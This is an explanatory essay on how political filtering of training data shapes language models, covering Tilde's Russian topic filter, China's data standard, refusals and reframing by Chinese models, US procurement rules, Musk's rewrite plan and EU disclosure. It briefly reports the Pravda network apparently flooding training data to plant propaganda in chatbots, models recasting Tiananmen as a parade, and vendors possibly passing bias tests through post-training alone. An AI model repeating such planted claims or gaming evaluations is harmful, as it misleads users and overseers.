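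The team first dropped entire websites, in every language, using public blocklists and lists of its own. The lists covered Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. According to investigations that Bergmanis and colleagues cite, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers. In one of those investigations, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

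The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. The team therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which contained about 5% of the Russian documents. They did not apply this filter to any other language.

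The paper's defence is that Russian law had already suppressed other views. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" effectively criminalise public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it is likely to repeat the official view, and how often that view appears is weak evidence of what Russian speakers believe. A model trained on this text could learn that nearly everyone who writes in Russian supports the war.

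The authors also describe removing the sanctioned websites as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. But the EU regulation, as they summarise it, bans broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, so applying it to training data takes some interpretation. They do not claim that any law required the topic filter.

The main objection to the topic filter is that it removed dissenting Russian texts too. Latent Dirichlet allocation sorts documents by vocabulary, and an article that praises the invasion uses many of the same words as one that condemns it. An exiled journalist's report, a soldier's letter against the war and a gay teenager's forum post would probably fall into the removed clusters. The Russian state had tried to silence such writers, and there were few of them to begin with. "History" is also a broad keyword, so some of the removed documents may have had nothing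 to do with modern politics.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuances, such as those found in forums. They do not report how many of the removed documents expressed disagreement with the government. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter. They also did not test the finished model for political bias, because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages.

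Under the earlier definition, whether removing a text is censorship depends on the reason for removing it. TildeOpen's filter is a difficult case because its rule selects texts by topic, but its purpose concerns a viewpoint. The filter seems to have been meant to stop a model from presenting a coerced opinion as the common one, which is different from hiding that opinion. But it left the model with hardly any Russian text containing either the official view or criticism of it.

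Tilde's argument justifies reducing the official view's share of the corpus better than it justifies removing the subjects. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 Russian documents about the war repeat the government's position and 500 oppose it. A curator could keep 500 of each, or could repeat the opposing documents 2.5 times, the most Tilde allowed for any text, and keep 1,250 of the pro-government documents.

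That would require a classifier that recognises each document's position on the war, and a decision about the right balance. Tilde's method needed only a list of topics. Such a classifier for Russian documents would also be useful to a censor.

The model can still learn about the war from its Ukrainian, English and other texts, which the topic filter did not cover. It is uncertain whether this helps people who ask in Russian, because Waight and colleagues found that political text has its largest effect in the language it is written in.

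Singling out Russian is also questionable. The authors say the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express many views on these topics, but TildeOpen was also trained on Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish. In the dataset from Li and colleagues, controlled outlets produced all the non-English state media pages from Serbia and Hungary and 93.5% of those from Turkey. Private media may still disagree with those governments, so the situations are not equivalent to Russia's. But a rule based on measured state control of the text would be easier to defend than one that names a language.

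### China: removal by rule

China requires AI companies to remove political viewpoints from training data. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services for the public. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Companies must ensure that their training data are lawful. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing process.

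A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the official filing and testing of AI services.

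The standard sets a 5% limit on what it calls "illegal and unhealthy information". Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample. If the sample exceeds the limit, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and must discard the source if it exceeds the same limit. A source can be a single website, a data supplier or an entire public dataset.

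Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles, and 60 of them contain prohibited content. At 6%, the site is over the limit, so the developer can't use the other 940 articles either. If only 40 articles contained prohibited content, the developer could collect from the site but would still have to filter out those 40, because the standard requires developers to filter all training data. Acceptable methods include keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

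The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content. Many would be uncontroversial in most countries, such as promoting terrorism, discriminating by ethnicity or sex, disclosing trade secrets and invading privacy. But the first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. Applying these rules removes text by viewpoint, since they could cover a calm essay in favour of Taiwan's independence but would not cover an equally calm essay against it.

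ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the draft standard used this single list of risks to define both "illegal" and "unhealthy". An earlier technical document had also referred to separate rules on online content. The merged definition puts criticism of the state and the theft of trade secrets under the same 5% limit.

An appendix describes how to check compliance. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. They also run an automatic check on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The developer should keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" group, and update it every week.

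A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. In its introduction to a translated draft, CSET says the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. It is harder to tell how strictly officials apply the 2025 rules. CSET doubts that the more demanding requirements can be enforced, because Chinese companies release models so quickly. But regulators have paid attention to data sources. An official report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, says that the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for crawling.

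### How models from China answer

Pan and Xu tested nine models, four of them Chinese, with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some answers were entirely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Two of the Chinese models were also in the 6% to 10% range.

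The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If censored training text were the only cause, the Chinese models should have had trouble mainly in Chinese. Refusals were also less common on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability cannot explain them. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause, but they note that their comparison is observational. It also doesn't separate the effects of the corpus, post-training and output filters, all of which the Chinese rules cover.

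*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that the corpus does not fully explain a model's bias. On questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's model was more biased towards Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, although bias from Chinese-language training text should have been stronger in Chinese. The study suggests, as speculation, that the developers may have trained the model to promote China's position to foreigners.

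Newer models refuse less, but they are not necessarily more informative. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined nine open models that read both images and text. The researchers showed them politically sensitive pictures, or named a sensitive subject in text, and had another language model judge whether each answer promoted the Chinese government's account. For example, a model might describe the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

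| Model from Alibaba, oldest first | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent answer about a parade gives no such warning. The Chinese standard may encourage models to answer this way instead of refusing, because it also requires them to answer a set of questions about China's political system, history and image, though this link is a guess.

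The percentages are also uncertain. Human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account, and the judging model identified fewer than half of the answers that most experts had marked. The four Qwen models also differ in size and design. Of the nine models, the Chinese ones promoted the official account more often, but Yang and colleagues could not establish that difference with statistical confidence. The effect of language was clearer, since every model promoted the official account more often when prompted in Chinese.

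### The United States: neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It concerns the models' outputs and does not require developers to remove anything from their training data. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers work.

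Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

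The word "intentionally" affects how the order applies to curation. Ordinary web text can contain two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, as in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. A model that inherits this lean might still comply because its developer did not intend it, whereas reweighting the documents to correct the lean would be a deliberate political choice. The order also begins its demand for neutrality by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a destructive ideology, which seems inconsistent.

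On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo that turned the order's principles into purchasing requirements. Vendors have to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that some models are exempt, including those that contractors use only incidentally for administration.

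In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. A vendor could also pass a test of its model's political answers by changing the post-training or the instructions given to the model, without changing the corpus.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

A month before Trump's order, Elon Musk proposed a much more radical treatment of training data. He had complained that the answers of Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, relied on biased sources. In June 2025, he wrote on X that xAI would use the next version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result. He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that were politically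 incorrect but true.

Correcting errors is ordinary curation, and other developers also train models on rewritten text. The difference is who decides what counts as an error. A rewritten essay on immigration might keep the topic but drop the author's argument, and a model trained only on the new version could never learn what the author had said. Tilde's topic filter at least leaves a gap that someone could notice, while rewriting can make thousands of people appear to hold one person's opinion.

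The public results have been more modest than the plan. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a rewritten corpus or showing that it had trained on one. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with several hundred thousand articles, many closely based on Wikipedia's. Readers can compare its articles with Wikipedia's, which they could not do with a private training corpus.

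### The European Union: a public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and synthetic data, and the websites that supplied the most crawled text. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to list everything they left out. A company could complete the template without revealing that it had removed 5% of its Russian documents because of their subject. The public knows about TildeOpen's filter because the team chose to describe it.

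| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standard | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Removal of listed content, including some political viewpoints |
| US order and memo of 2025 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Neutral, accurate answers, and information about bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A public summary of the training content |

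Other EU laws can still lead developers to remove text, as the sanctions on Russian media did in Tilde's case.

### What outsiders would need to see

Published criteria are the easiest evidence to provide. China's standard is public, so anyone can see that it targets viewpoints. Publishing a rule doesn't make it fair, but it lets people who disagree say exactly what they object to. The level of detail also matters. Bergmanis and colleagues name the four subjects they removed, but they don't list the keywords or report how many of the 200 clusters they dropped, so readers can't tell how much ordinary history was removed with the propaganda.

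A record of what a filter removed would show how much of it was political dissent. Suppose Tilde let Russian speakers read 400 randomly chosen documents that its filter removed, and they found that 20 of the documents opposed the government. Dissenting texts would then be about 5% of what the filter removed, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. A few people could do this in a week. Copyright or privacy may prevent a company from publishing the documents, but the company could still let independent reviewers read a sample.

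China's standard also requires developers to document where their data came from, and assessors check the results of their sampling. Officials use these records to confirm that developers have removed enough political content. Readers would need the same information to judge whether developers have removed too much, but they cannot get it.

Outsiders can test a filter's effects more exactly if they have an unfiltered version of the corpus, as they did for C4. They can compare the two versions, or train a small model on each and ask both models the same political questions. Tilde drew mostly on public collections, so another team could probably reconstruct much of its Russian text. A difference between the versions doesn't necessarily mean that the filter added bias, because the filtered corpus can be more balanced than the original if state-coordinated articles already dominate a subject.

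When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can still compare its model with rivals. Pan and Xu could tell that the Chinese models' refusals were unusual because models from outside China rarely refused the same questions. But models from different companies differ in many ways at once. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation policies, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Rival models also learn from many of the same web pages, and comparing them will not reveal a view that they all lack.

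Most developers disclosed little of this in 2025 and 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave major AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI, whose owner had proposed rewriting human knowledge, scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

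Reflection's 2026 report on Beam omits the details of its safety filters. Such secrecy is not technically necessary, since the Olmo team published its data. Companies may withhold these details because of competition or copyright claims, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a company has removed a political view or only spam.
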